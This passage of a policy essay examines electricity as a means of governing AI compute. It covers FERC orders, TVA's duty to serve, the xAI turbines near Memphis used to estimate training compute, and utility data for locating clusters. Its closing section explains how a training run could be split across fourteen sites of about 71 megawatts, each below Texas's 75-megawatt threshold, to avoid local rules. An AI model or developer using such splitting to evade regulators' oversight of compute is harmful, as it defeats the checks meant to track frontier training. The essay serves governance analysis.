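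The orders don't themselves change any grid operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They wouldn't have helped xAI in Memphis or anyone on the Texas grid, because neither TVA nor ERCOT is among the six operators that received them. Improving the queue for grid connections also doesn't increase the supply of electricity. FERC separately gave the six operators 30 days to explain how they would ensure enough generation for existing and new large users.

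### What control over electricity amounts to

When the TVA board approved xAI's power supply, Jeff Lyash, the chief executive at the time, told LPM (2024), "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes." TVA could still decide when it would supply the power and on what conditions. But unlike a chip owner, which can usually choose its customers, a utility with a duty to serve can't turn away a developer because it dislikes the developer's models.

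Control over electricity is an effective way to delay AI development but a poor way to choose which systems get built. In an emergency, ERCOT can make a site cut its power without knowing whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Whoever has operational control of the chips decides which work to stop. The Texas law sets requirements for generators, land and money, but doesn't require anyone to disclose what the chips will compute.

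A utility's refusal to supply power also doesn't take chips out of use permanently. Their owner can ship them to a state or country with spare power, though finding a building there may take months or years. One utility can therefore lower U, the compute available elsewhere, only by the compute of the chips it would have powered, and often only for a while. To stop a determined developer, a government would have to act at every site, including those with their own generators. Cutting the power also wouldn't delete saved weights.

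The Memphis case shows how the use of a site can affect its power supply. The federal government defended the turbines because the military was using Grok. The judge found the military's use irrelevant to the Clean Air Act, but the Justice Department might not have helped a developer without military customers.

### Electricity as evidence

Power use can show where large amounts of computing might be happening. Without going inside the Southaven site, the NAACP's lawyers got the turbine models from emails between xAI's consultant and the state, and counted the turbines in aerial photographs. A thermal camera showed that at least 9 of the 18 turbines were hot on 31 October 2025.

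An outsider can use a count of the turbines to estimate a rough upper limit on training. If 495 megawatts powered 454,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days at 30% of their rated speed, the chips could do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 35 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. With only half of the turbines running, the limit would be half as large, still enough to train a model well above the threshold. The count doesn't show whether the site is training such a model, because answering users' requests also takes power.

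Governments could get similar information from utilities more cheaply. In Texas, ERCOT can already see what large customers tell their utilities about their connections, although the information is meant for planning the grid and the law keeps individual customers' details confidential. A regulator looking for large AI clusters could start with a list of these sites and ask each operator who its tenants were. Sites that generate their own power might be missing from that list, but the regulator could look for them through gas purchases, air permit applications and neighbours' complaints.

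A fixed threshold in megawatts also allows more compute each year. By OpenAI's figures, 75 megawatts would have run about 39,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 69,000 two years later. To keep finding clusters of the same computing power, a government would have to keep lowering the threshold.

### Spreading a training run over several sites

A developer that can't get a gigawatt in one place may be able to get 100 megawatts at each of ten sites. Inference is easy to spread across sites, but training is harder because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights.

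For a model with 100 billion weights, sending 200 gigabytes of adjustments over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes 16 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange adjustments after every step, the chips could spend more time idle than computing. If each site instead trains its own copy for 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, the exchange adds only 0.3% to the training time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which could make the final model worse.

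Experiments suggest that the loss can be small. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues trained language models on eight separate groups of chips. The models performed as well as with ordinary training, although the groups communicated 500 times less. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles and colleagues found that the method kept working as models grew and, with careful tuning, could outperform ordinary training. Their models were still far smaller than frontier models, for which a failed run costs much more.

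Splitting a run across sites also makes local rules easier to avoid. Fourteen sites of about 71 megawatts would provide a gigawatt, and none would reach the 75-megawatt threshold in Texas. A blackout or a court order at one site would stop only a fourteenth of the chips. But the developer would need fourteen buildings, each with its own power connection, and fast links between them. Those links can also take time, as SpaceX found at Colossus 1.
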